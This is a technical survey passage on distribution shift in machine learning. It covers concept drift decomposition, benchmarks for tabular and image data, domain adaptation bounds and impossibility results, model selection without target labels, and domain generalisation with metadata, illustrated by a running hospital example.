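When a model does worse on a new domain, developers may want to know how much of the loss comes from each kind of change. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, use a formula for this called DISDE, from earlier work by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky. Let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at input x in the source and in the target, and let S be a distribution over inputs that occur in both. Then

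R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = (E_S[r_P(X)] − E_P[r_P(X)]) + E_S[r_Q(X) − r_P(X)] + (E_Q[r_Q(X)] − E_S[r_Q(X)])

The middle term compares the losses at the same inputs, so it measures concept drift. The two outer terms keep the losses fixed and change the input distribution, so together they measure the effect of the change in P(X).

Whether the formula attributes a rise in risk to concept drift or to a change in inputs depends on which variables X includes, even if the model and its predictions stay the same. For example, the risk of the model "old means ill" rises from 0.16 to 0.22 when smoking disappears. If X is age, the expected loss for old patients rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and their share stays at 0.2, so the middle term is 0.06 and the formula attributes the whole increase to concept drift. If X is age and smoking, the expected loss is the same before and after at every input that occurs in both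 periods, so the middle term is zero and the formula attributes the whole increase to the change in inputs.

DISDE also requires labels from the target to estimate r_Q, and enough overlap between the domains. If two hospitals have few kinds of patient in common, the middle term describes only those few. The outer terms then include the losses on all other patients, even where the model fails because the relation between input and label differs between the hospitals. Each result also applies to only one model. For example, the same fall in illness raises the risk of "old means ill" by 0.06 and lowers the risk of "nobody is ill" by 0.06.

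Some measures in use do not capture concept drift. For three of their datasets, Cheng and colleagues estimate the change in P(Y|X) by comparing a neural network's internal signals on source inputs with those on target inputs. The calculation does not use target labels, so in the hospital example the estimate would be zero however much the probability of illness changed.

### How common concept drift is in data tables

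How common concept drift is seems to depend on the type of data. Mougan and colleagues point out that a dog looks like a dog in any collection of pictures, so the relation between image and label often stays the same. They contrast this with an example from tabular data (rows of records with a fixed set of columns), shopping before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the same contrast and attribute the prevalence of concept drift in tables to missing variables, as in the smoking example.

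WhyShift, which Liu, Wang and co-workers released in 2023, is a collection of real changes in tabular data that identifies the kind of change behind each loss of accuracy. The researchers compared 22 methods on its five datasets. According to *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024), methods designed for robustness did not consistently improve accuracy on the new domain, and tree-based models did better but still lost accuracy there. Cheng and colleagues list six of the WhyShift settings, all based on US census surveys. Concept drift dominates in the three moves between places: from California to Puerto Rico when predicting income, from Mississippi to Hawaii when predicting who has moved house, and from Nebraska to Louisiana when predicting public health insurance. Changes in the inputs dominate in the other three, one of which follows insurance in New York from 2010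 to 2017, while the other two change the share of younger people. Concept drift was therefore more prominent between places than over time, although six selected settings cannot show how common either kind of change is in general.

Zeng and colleagues tested many more pairs of places, training on one US state and testing on another for three census tasks, with 2,550 pairs per task. They converted each row into text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. Fine-tuning this network on 32 labelled examples from the target state improved its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.2 percentage points on the insurance task, and by 5.4 points on the 500 worst pairs. The improvement was greater where DISDE showed more concept drift, so a few target labels can help a lot when P(Y|X) has changed.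 The models without fine-tuning also relied on target labels, because the researchers used 32 of them to choose the training settings.

### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues argue that concept drift in tables mostly comes from hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both the inputs and the label. They examined eight yes/no prediction tasks from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), such as predicting who receives food stamps or returns to hospital. For each task they estimated the mutual information between the domain and the label given the inputs, which is zero if P(Y|X) is the same in every domain. They made similar estimates for P(X), P(Y) and P(X|Y). All four estimates were above zero in every task, which Reddy and colleagues took as evidence of hidden confounding.

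The estimates for concept drift cannot be right as they stand. In seven of the eight tasks they lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but a yes/no label carries at most one bit of information. The four quantities also have to satisfy an identity:

I(Y; E|X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E|Y) − I(X; E)

where E is the domain. Putting the other three estimates into it gives values for concept drift between about 0.02 for unemployment and 0.42 for public health insurance. These are still positive in every task, so the data do suggest some concept drift, though much less than the published figures.

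These measurements give weaker support for hidden confounding. If a state changes its rules on food stamps and its population also grows older for unrelated reasons, all four distributions can change even though no factor affects both the inputs and the label. Reddy and colleagues also offer a proof that, under hidden confounding, models should learn relations specific to each domain. The proof combines two inequalities, but the identity above implies that both can hold only if they are equalities, so the proof covers at most a special case.

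Their simulation is more convincing. Y increases with X within every domain, but a hidden factor has a different average in each, and a straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Adding summary statistics of X for each domain, such as its mean and spread, corrects the direction of the slope. On the real tasks, the tree-based method XGBoost averaged 77.0% accuracy in new domains, compared with 64.9% for IRM and 63.1% for VREx, which are both designed to find relations common to all domains. Each average covers five random choices of training settings, so it partly reflects how sensitive the method is to tuning.

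### TabPFN v2 under both kinds of change

TabPFN v2 is a neural network trained on many artificial tables. Given a new table with only some rows labelled, it predicts the missing labels without further training. Cheng and colleagues compared it with six other models on nine datasets, the six WhyShift settings and three from TableShift, each with at most about 50,000 rows. They ranked the models on four measures of performance under shift. The tree-based models CatBoost and XGBoost had average ranks of 2.00 and 2.25, while TabPFN v2 averaged 4.25, tied with two other neural models.

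Cheng and colleagues also compared XGBoost and TabPFN v2 under covariate shift and concept drift. Both models were more accurate under covariate shift. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 in both cases, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift, and they conclude that TabPFN v2 is better suited to covariate shift than to concept drift.

However, the groups contain different prediction tasks, and some of the difference between them is unrelated to the shift. On test data from the source domains, XGBoost already averages 81% in the three WhyShift settings with mainly concept drift and 85% in the other three. TabPFN v2 is slightly ahead of XGBoost in both groups on this data but falls behind after the shift, which suggests that it is less robust. Comparing how robust it is to the two kinds of change would require the same task under both.

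### Training on past periods to predict for a future one

When the source domains are successive periods, their order can show a trend. Suppose the probability of illness among the old was 0.60, 0.57, 0.54 and 0.51 in four successive years. Training on all four years, or on the last year alone, produces the rule "old means ill". A developer who extends the trend expects a probability of 0.42 three years later, when "old means ill" would have a risk of 0.196 and "nobody is ill" a risk of 0.164. The developer can therefore choose the better rule for that year even though none of the four observed years supports it.

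Temporal domain generalisation is the attempt to do this automatically. Helli and colleagues define it as training on periods up to some date and predicting for later ones. The model also receives the date of each period, including those it predicts for.

Wild-Time, a benchmark from 2022, contains five datasets that change over time, most of them not tabular. Helli and colleagues report that none of the 13 methods its developers tested consistently did better than pooled training. DRAIN and GI model the trend explicitly. DRAIN uses a recurrent network to predict a model's parameters for the next period, while GI takes time as an input and adds a loss term that depends on how predictions change over time. Helli and colleagues left both out of their main comparison because neither could extrapolate beyond the near future.

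Their own method, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, learns from artificial examples of drift. They generated about 30 million artificial tables from random causal models, in which each variable depends on some of the others. In each model, a few of these dependencies change over time, and a second random model determines how. They trained the network to predict labels in later periods from data on earlier ones, then tested it on 18 other datasets, without retraining, against the best of several standard models:

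| Test datasets | Measure | Best standard model | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 artificial | Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 |
| 8 artificial | ROC AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| 10 real | Accuracy | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| 10 real | ROC AUC | 0.820 | 0.822 |

ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On real data the gain in this measure is 0.002, well within the confidence intervals of about ±0.01. The gain in accuracy is larger, and the network's predicted probabilities are also closer to the observed frequencies. Helli and colleagues suggest that the artificial datasets change more between training and test, and that real changes are more complex and harder to extrapolate. Cheng and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because they believed its code was not public, although Helli and colleagues say they released it.

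The same experiments tested the simpler strategy of training only on the most recent period. Compared with training on all periods without dates, this raised CatBoost's ROC AUC from 0.613 to 0.684 on the artificial data but lowered it from 0.794 to 0.752 on the real data. Discarding older data seems to help only when the relation between input and label has changed enough to outweigh the loss of examples.

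All these methods assume that the drift follows a pattern visible in past periods. A slow decline in illness could satisfy this assumption, but if a new vaccine cuts the probability from 0.51 to 0.3 within a year, the four earlier years contain no sign of the change. Drift-Resilient TabPFN specifically assumes that only a few dependencies change and that they do so as a function of time. *Learning from Data Streams* defines concept drift as unforeseeable, so a change that developers can extrapolate would not count as drift under that definition.

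## Domain adaptation: what data from the target make possible

Domain adaptation uses data from the target, such as a sample showing that 90% of the geriatric ward's patients are old. Its variants differ in what developers have from each domain.

### Variants of domain adaptation

| Variant | From the source | From the target |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled examples | A few labelled examples |
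| Semi-supervised | Labelled examples | A few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs |
| Unsupervised | Labelled examples | Unlabelled inputs |
| Source-free | A trained model | Unlabelled inputs |

"Unsupervised" refers only to the target, since the source examples still have labels. In multi-source adaptation, the labelled examples come from several domains, and developers must also decide how much weight to give each domain. Source-free adaptation works without the source data, so it suits a hospital that may share a model but not its patients' records. *Model Adaptation* (2025) describes a source-free method that generates training images in the style of the target. On images of digits and signs, its accuracy was comparable to or better than that of methods that used the source data. Unlike test-time adaptation, source-free adaptation takes place before the model goes into use.

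When the target data have no labels, a model can learn from its own predictions, which is called self-training. In the simplest version, described by Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, developers train a model on the source, use it to label the target inputs, and train a new model on both sets. Mistakes in these pseudo-labels become training data, so newer methods keep updating the labels and give less weight to uncertain ones. In self-supervised pre-training, developers first train the network on a task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words, and then on the labelled source data. Alignment methods instead penalise features that differ between the domains.

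Self-training would not help in the ward if age were the only input. The rule "old means ill" gives every old patient the pseudo-label "ill", and a new model trained on those labels learns the same rule. Self-training can help only when the inputs contain other information that the new model can learn to use.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule can do on the target, given how it does on the source. Let H be the set of rules from which the developers choose. For two classes and the 0–1 loss, every rule h in H satisfies

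R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ

Here R_P(h) is the error on the source, which developers can estimate from source labels.

The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, measures how much the two domains' input distributions differ. Any two rules in H disagree on some set of inputs, which can have different probabilities in the source and the target. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs of rules. Developers can estimate the divergence, like importance weights, from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. If the best such classifier assigns old patients to the ward and the rest to the hospital, it misclassifies 20% of hospital patients and 10% of ward patients, so half the divergence is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7.

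The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule can achieve. Estimating it requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that developers with enough of them to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

The proof compares h with h*, the rule that has the smallest joint error. Whenever h is wrong about a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so

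R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*)

The probability of disagreement in the target exceeds that in the source by at most half the divergence:

Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q)

Where the rules disagree on a source example, one of them must be wrong, so

P(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h*)

Combining the three gives the bound, because R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) = λ. The proof doesn't require P(Y|X) to stay the same, so the bound also holds under concept drift. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced a related measure, the discrepancy distance, for other loss functions.

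### The bound for the geriatric ward

Any two of the four rules on age can disagree about the young, the old, everybody or nobody. The share of old patients is 0.2 in the hospital and 0.9 in the ward, so half the divergence is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70. Of the four rules, "old means ill" has the smallest joint error, 0.16 + 0.37 = 0.53.

| Rule | Error in the hospital | Joint error | Bound for the ward | True error in the ward |
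|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old means ill | 0.16 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| Nobody is ill | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.43 | 0.55 |
| Everybody is ill | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.03 | 0.45 |
| Young means ill | 0.84 | 1.47 | 2.07 | 0.63 |

For "old means ill" the bound is 0.16 + 0.70 + 0.53 = 1.39, which is valid but uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 1. The bound does not help us choose between rules either. The divergence and λ are the same for all four, so it ranks them by their error in the hospital. This puts "nobody is ill" ahead of "everybody is ill", although "everybody is ill" makes fewer mistakes in the ward.

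The excess comes from the second and third inequalities in the proof. "Old means ill" is itself the rule with the smallest joint error, so it never disagrees with h*, and the first inequality gives exactly 0.37. The second adds 0.70 for a divergence that does not affect this rule, and the third adds 0.16 twice. In practice, developers must also allow for error in estimating the divergence from samples. With 10,000 unlabelled patients from each domain and 95% confidence, the formula of Ben-David and colleagues adds another 0.26.

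The bound can be informative when the labels are nearly certain and the domains are similar. If the probability of illness were 0.02 among the young and 0.98 among the old, and 30% of the ward's patients were old, the bound would be 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.16, while the true error would be 0.02.

Pure concept drift changes only λ. When the rate of illness among the old fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and the age distribution of patients stayed the same, the divergence was zero and λ was 0.34. But λ would have been 0.32 without any drift, because even the best rule based on age makes errors in both periods. A large λ can therefore mean either that the domains conflict or that the labels are hard to predict.

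### Comparing sources and using a few target labels

Although the bound rarely gives a useful error rate, its terms can help developers decide which source to use. Ben-David and colleagues tested this by classifying Amazon reviews of five kinds of product as positive or negative, with clothing as the target. They estimated the distance between product types with a linear classifier trained to distinguish their reviews, and more distant sources led to more errors on clothing. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, which is useless as an error rate, but the ranking of the sources was still informative. *PAS* (2026) proposes a newer score for ranking sources and pre-trained models before adaptation. On four image benchmarks, the score picked the best source in most cases.

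A mixture of sources can be closer to the target than any single source. Suppose a nursing home has only old patients, with the same probability of illness. Its half-divergence from the ward is 0.1 and the hospital's is 0.7, but a mixture with one eighth of its weight on the hospital has 90% old patients, exactly as the ward does. Developers need only the ages of the ward's patients to find these weights.

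With a few target labels, developers can choose the rule that minimises α × target error + (1 − α) × source error. Raising α reduces the effect of differences between the domains but relies more on the small target sample. Ben-David and colleagues derived the α that minimises a version of their bound. With more than about d/A² target labels, where d is the VC dimension and A is roughly half the divergence plus λ, this α is 1, which means ignoring the source data, however many there are. With values close to those of the reviews, d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 labels.

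### Which assumptions are enough

If the divergence and λ are both small, the bound guarantees that a rule with a low source error also has a low target error. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method using labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs can guarantee a low target error given only one of these two conditions, even if covariate shift also holds.

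The divergence can be small even when no rule in H works well on both source and target. Suppose the input is a blood test result, a whole number from 1 to 2,000. Source results are spread evenly over the odd numbers and target results over the even ones, and H consists of the rules "ill if the result is below t". Any two of these rules disagree only on the results between their thresholds. That range contains almost the same share of source and target patients, so half the divergence is only 0.001.

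All the source patients are healthy. The target patients may be all healthy or all ill, and the developers' data look the same in both cases. A method that is right about 80% of the target patients in one case is therefore right about 20% in the other, so any method has an error of at least 50% in at least one case. If the target patients are all ill, λ is close to 1. The covariate shift assumption holds in both cases, because no test result occurs in both domains.

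**A good joint rule without a small divergence.** Let the input be a number between 0 and 1, and let H contain the rules "1 below t, otherwise 0". Source inputs are spread evenly, with the label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and the label 1 elsewhere. All target inputs lie above 0.95, and their labels are either all 1 or all 0. If the target labels are all 1, the rule "always 1" makes no errors on the target and 10% on the source. If they are all 0, "1 below 0.85" makes no errors on the target and 5% on the source. A good joint rule exists in both cases, but it cannot be identified from the data. The proof satisfies covariate shift by alternating source and target points above 0.95, as in the blood test.

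Reweighting the source to resemble the target does not solve this problem. Developers who reweight will choose "always 1", because every source example above 0.95 has the label 1, whereas those who use ordinary training will choose "1 below 0.85". Either choice has a target error of zero in one case and 100% in the other.

In both constructions, developers could distinguish the two cases with a single labelled target example, but not with unlabelled examples alone, however many they had. They can use unlabelled inputs to check whether the divergence is small, but they have to assume that λ is small.

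These worst-case theorems show that the assumptions do not guarantee success, but adaptation may still work on real data, where labels rarely depend on whether a test result is odd or even. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) describes the assumption that nearby inputs usually have the same label, which excludes such patterns. If covariate shift also holds and the source has enough examples wherever the target does, developers can give each target input the label of its nearest source example, and the error has a provable limit. However, the part of this limit that depends on sample size shrinks very slowly when each input has many features. With 20 features, halving it takes about two million times as much source data.

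Without the assumption about nearby inputs, adaptation can require far more data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assumed covariate shift, a source at least half as dense as the target at every input, and a known, very simple class of rules, at least one of which makes no errors on the target. Even so, the number of examples needed can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, their formula gives about 870 trillion examples for an error of at most 10% with 90% probability. They also proved that most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, so such inputs can replace source labels in some settings.

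### Unlabelled data in the WILDS benchmark

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with real changes of domain, such as new hospitals, countries or cameras. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of them and tested whether existing methods could use these to improve accuracy. For six datasets, the unlabelled examples came from the target domains. For the other two, iWildCam and CivilComments, no unlabelled target data were available, so the examples came from additional domains.

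The researchers compared pooled training with seven methods, though not every method suited every dataset. CORAL and DANN align features. Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student are forms of self-training. SwAV and masked language modelling pre-train the network without labels. The researchers chose each method's settings using labelled data from separate validation domains, so they used no target labels for training or tuning.

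| Dataset and task | Measure on the target | Pooled training | Best method with unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue images | Accuracy | 82.0 | 91.4 (SwAV) |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) |
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellite images | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in photographs | Average accuracy over domains | 50.5 | 49.3 (Noisy Student) |
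| OGB-MolPCBA: activity of molecules | Average precision | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) |
| Amazon: star ratings of reviews | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modelling) |
| iWildCam: animals in camera-trap photographs | F1 averaged over species | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Accuracy in the worst group | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) |

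Unlabelled target data clearly helped on only two of the six datasets that had them, Camelyon17 and FMoW. Of the 27 combinations of method and dataset tested across the six, only four beat pooled training: Noisy Student and SwAV on each of those two datasets. On Camelyon17, DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch scored between 11 and 14 points below pooled training.

Data augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images, needs no unlabelled data. On Camelyon17 it raised the accuracy of pooled training from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than the one from adding SwAV afterwards. The alterations included random colour changes, which imitate the different tissue stains that hospitals use.

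The researchers also had the true labels for FMoW's "unlabelled" images. Ordinary training with these labels raised accuracy in the worst region by 23.9 points, to 58.7%. The best method that didn't use them gained 3.0 points, about an eighth as much.

All the methods except CORAL beat pooled training on a standard photograph-to-sketch test, so faulty implementations probably do not explain the poor results. Success on such tests seems to be a weak predictor of success under real changes of domain.

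### Newer tests with large pre-trained networks

Developers now often start from networks already trained on huge image collections, which changes the comparison. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) returned to iWildCam and FMoW with one such network, DINOv3. They gave CORAL and DANN unlabelled images from the test set.

| Training | Target inputs used? | iWildCam (F1) | FMoW (worst-group accuracy) |
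|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | No | 43.4 | 40.5 |
| DANN | Yes | 38.5 | 46.2 |
| CORAL | Yes | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Small classifier on the unchanged network | No | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| Self-supervised training on source images, then a small classifier | No | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| FINO | No | 52.9 | 53.3 |

FINO, the researchers' own method, supplements self-supervised training with information about how and where each image was taken. On FMoW, alignment had not helped in 2021 but now beat fine-tuning by more than five points. On iWildCam, it lost about five points, and leaving the network unchanged worked far better. On both datasets, the best results came from methods that used no target inputs. But the comparison does not show whether such inputs are useful, because it left out Noisy Student and SwAV, the two methods that had worked in 2021.

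*ExPLoRA* (2024) also found that further pre-training on iWildCam's training images worked better than on the extra unlabelled ones, and suggests that the starting network had already seen many animals.

Englert and colleagues studied domain adaptation for street scenes in self-driving, where target images are easy to collect. The model had to assign each pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. They scored it by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. With computer-generated source images, adaptation initially improved the score by 8 points over fine-tuning on the source alone. The gain fell to 2 points with better generated images and disappeared with varied real source images. After adaptation from generated images, the model needed only one sixteenth of the labels in the target dataset, Cityscapes, to reach 85 mIoU, the same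 score as a model trained on all of them.

### Choosing a model without target labels

Without target labels, developers also cannot measure which method or setting works best. Published results often avoid this problem by using labels that real users would lack. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that, for every method it compares on two image benchmarks, the reported figure is the best target accuracy, selected using target labels.

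In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) measured how much model selection matters. They trained ten adaptation algorithms for seven transfers between collections of brain scans or chest X-rays, and saved 150 versions of each model. Choosing the best version with target labels gave an average accuracy of 90.8%. The best existing criterion that needs no target labels gave 81.5%. Their own method, which picks the model that agrees most with a consensus of promising candidates, gave 84.5%. The 90.8% is somewhat optimistic because the same labels were used to select and score the model, but the gap of 6 to 9 points is larger than many of the gains reported for adaptation methods.

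Target inputs can help in choosing which version of a model to use, even if the model does not train on them. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) reports a test on Camelyon17 with three source hospitals and one target hospital. In one run, the loss on source validation data was lowest after eight passes through the training data, but the model did best on the target after the first pass. Selection using pseudo-labels for half of the target images correctly picked the version from the first pass. Over several runs, the chosen model's target loss was on average 0.39 above the lowest available when the choice was based on pseudo-labels, and 1.66 above it when the choice was based on source data.

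## Domain generalisation and what can be guaranteed without target data

Domain adaptation prepares a model for one known target, but domain generalisation often has no single target. For example, a company that sells a diagnostic model wants it to work in whichever hospitals buy it later. To define success, developers have to state which unseen domains matter and how to combine the model's risks on them.

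### Competing definitions

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) credits Blanchard and co-workers with first formulating the problem in 2011, followed by Muandet and co-workers in 2013. In their formulation, the source domains and the future target domain are drawn independently from a distribution over domains, such as all the hospitals in a country. The aim is a low average risk on a random new domain.

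In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) set the stricter aim of finding a model whose error exceeds a fixed tolerance τ on very few domains. A third definition uses the error on the worst domain in some set G.

| Aim | Quantity to keep low |
|---|---|
| Low average risk | E_D[R_D(f)], where D is a random new domain |
| Low worst-case risk | The maximum of R_D(f) over all domains D in G |
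| Low risk on nearly all domains | The probability that R_D(f) > τ for a random new domain D |

These aims can favour different models. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one rule has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while another has no errors on half of the domains and an error of 0.5 on the other half. The second rule has the lower average risk (0.25), so pooled training on equally large samples selects it. The first has the lower worst-case risk. With τ = 0.3, it also meets the third aim on every domain, whereas the second fails on half of them.

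A low average error guarantees that most domains have an error of at most τ only if the average is far below τ. If the average is r, at most a fraction r/τ of the domains can have an error above τ. For example, if the average is 0.03, at most a tenth of the domains can have an error above 0.3. An average of 0.25 is compatible with an error of 1 on a quarter of the domains.

Any of these aims can also apply when there is only one source domain, which Zhou and colleagues' survey calls single-source domain generalisation. One hospital's records don't show how hospitals differ, so a guarantee has to come from an assumption about other hospitals. Suppose the probability of illness at each age is the same everywhere and the share of old patients differs between hospitals by at most 0.1. Then each of the four rules on age does at most 0.05 worse in another hospital than in the source.

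### What the model can use at prediction time

The definitions also differ in what the model receives as input. In the 2011 formulation, the prediction depends on the input x and on P(X) in the target domain, which developers can estimate from unlabelled target inputs. The original application was flow cytometry, in which a machine measures thousands of cells from each patient and the task is to decide, for example, which of them are lymphocytes. Each patient is a domain. A new patient's cells are all available at once, without labels, so the model can use the whole sample to classify each cell.

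Later surveys, including those by Wang, Lan and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, define the model as a function of x alone. Zhu and colleagues attribute this narrower definition largely to the image datasets that most researchers have used, in which a single classifier can recognise a dog in a photograph, a painting or a sketch. The difference matters when the correct prediction for the same input varies between domains, because a function of x alone has to give the same prediction in every domain.

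Zhu and colleagues extend the 2011 formulation to any domain metadata M, such as a description of the image style or the age of the person who labelled a text. Developers have M for every source domain during training and for the target at prediction time. The model learns how to use M during training, so it does not have to be retrained for the target, unlike in test-time adaptation. The theory assumes that once the domain is known, M adds no information about X or Y.

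### Three levels of knowledge about the domain

Let R_pool be the lowest average risk of any rule that uses x alone, R_M the lowest for rules that also use the metadata, and R_full the lowest for rules that use x and know the domain exactly. Zhu and colleagues show that

R_pool ≥ R_M ≥ R_full

A rule with more information can always ignore it, so extra information cannot raise the lowest possible risk.

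Suppose two kinds of laboratory, A and B, are equally common, and a patient with a certain test result is ill with probability 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B. Every patient in this example has that result. A register lists each laboratory's kind and is correct for 80% of the laboratories of each kind.

- Without information about the laboratory, the probability of illness is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. The best prediction is "ill", which is wrong for 45% of patients.
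- If the register says A, the probability of illness is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the best prediction is "ill", with an error of 0.24. If it says B, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, so the best prediction is "healthy", with an error of 0.34. The average is 0.29.
- If the kind of laboratory is known, the errors are 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B, or 0.15 on average.

The register lowers the risk only if it is accurate enough to change a prediction. If it were right less than about 57% of the time, "ill" would still be the better prediction even for laboratories listed as B, and the risk would stay at 0.45.

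Zhu and colleagues use these risks to distinguish domain generalisation from domain adaptation. Adaptation from several sources aims at R_full because it has one fixed target, whereas domain generalisation aims at the expected risk on a random new domain. This description fits adaptation well when target labels are plentiful. Unlabelled target inputs reveal P(X) but not P(Y|X), so with those alone the realistic limit is R_M, with P(X) as the metadata. P(X) can still provide information about P(Y|X) if developers have enough source domains to learn how the two vary together, which they cannot learn from a single source.

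### How much metadata can reduce the risk

The gain from metadata, R_pool − R_M, depends on how often the best rule with metadata disagrees with the best rule without it, and on how confident the rule with metadata is when they disagree. Zhu and colleagues measure confidence by the margin, the difference in probability between the two most likely labels. They prove that the gain is at most the probability that the rules disagree, and at least the average margin over all cases, counting the margin as zero where the rules agree.

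In the laboratory example, the rules disagree when the register entry is B, which happens half the time. The margin is then 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32, so the lower limit is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. This equals the actual gain, 0.45 − 0.29, as it always does when there are only two labels.

A second theorem gives a simpler limit for what Zhu and colleagues call posterior drift, a strong form of concept drift between domains. They require that the margin is at least γ for every input and every value of the metadata. They also require that two values of M, drawn independently for the same input, lead to different best predictions with probability at least ε. Then

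R_pool − R_M ≥ γε/2

The factor of one half arises because a rule without metadata can give only one answer at each input. If that answer is best for a share π of the metadata values, the rule differs from the best prediction with probability 1 − π. Two random values of M both have that answer as their best with probability π², so their best answers differ with probability at most 1 − π² = (1 + π)(1 − π) ≤ 2(1 − π). The rule therefore differs from the best prediction at least half as often as the best answers for two random values of M differ from each other. Each such error adds at least γ to the loss.

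For the laboratories, the smaller of the two margins is 0.32, and two randomly chosen register entries differ half the time. So the guaranteed gain is 0.32 × 0.5/2 = 0.08, which is half the actual gain of 0.16.

Under concept drift, knowing the laboratory does not always reduce error. If the test result meant illness with probability 0.9 in laboratory A and 0.6 in laboratory B, P(Y|X) would differ, but "ill" would be the best prediction in both. The error would be 0.25 with or without knowledge of the laboratory.

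### When one classifier is best everywhere

If the same rule is best in every domain, all three risks are equal and metadata cannot improve on the best rule that uses x alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this explains why pooled training is hard to beat on standard image benchmarks. The same rule can be best in every domain when, for example, no input occurs in more than one domain, as with photographs and sketches, because no input can then require two different labels.

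Metadata may still help if the available rules are too simple. In an example from the same paper, domain 1 has inputs between 0 and 2 and the label is positive above 1, while domain 2 has inputs between 4 and 6 and the label is positive above 5. A rule with a single threshold cannot fit both. If 60% of cases come from domain 1, the best threshold is 1, which mislabels half of the cases in domain 2, for an overall error of 0.2. If the threshold can depend on the domain, the error is zero. A more flexible rule could also reach zero error from the input alone, so the advantage of metadata disappears as the model class grows.

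The argument concerns the best rules for the whole distribution over domains, including unseen ones. It does not show that pooled training on a few source domains finds such a rule. In Ben-David's example, the label depends on the hundredth decimal digit. One classifier is perfect in both domains, but a model trained on the source can still be wrong about every target input.

### Experiments with metadata

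Zhu and colleagues tested the theory with domain-informed ERM, their name for ordinary empirical risk minimisation with the metadata as an extra input. They compared it with pooled training, in which each source domain has the same total weight, whatever its size, to match the average over domains.

| Dataset | Metadata | Do the test domains occur in training? | Accuracy without metadata | Accuracy with metadata |
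|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment labels | Profile of the annotator | Yes | 49.1 | 90.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 20 other reviews by the same person | No | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| PACS images, small CLIP model | Name of the style | No | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| PACS images, large CLIP model | Name of the style | No | 98.6 | 98.6 |

In the sentiment dataset, people rated texts on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and each annotator is a domain. Annotators often disagreed. Five people rated one sentence about old people's appearance, and two found it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. A rule that uses only the sentence can match at most two of these ratings. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on 59,235 ratings with the annotator's profile written out next to the text, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5%.

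However, this experiment did not test the model on unseen domains. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, used the same dataset and state that its training and test sets have the same annotators. They count 1,481 annotators in total, the number Zhu and colleagues give for the training set alone. The 878 people in the test set had therefore also supplied training data, which averages about 40 ratings per annotator. The profile has twelve entries, including age, income, region and politics, so it could often identify one person. The model may have learned the habits of particular annotators instead of how ratings depend on age or region.

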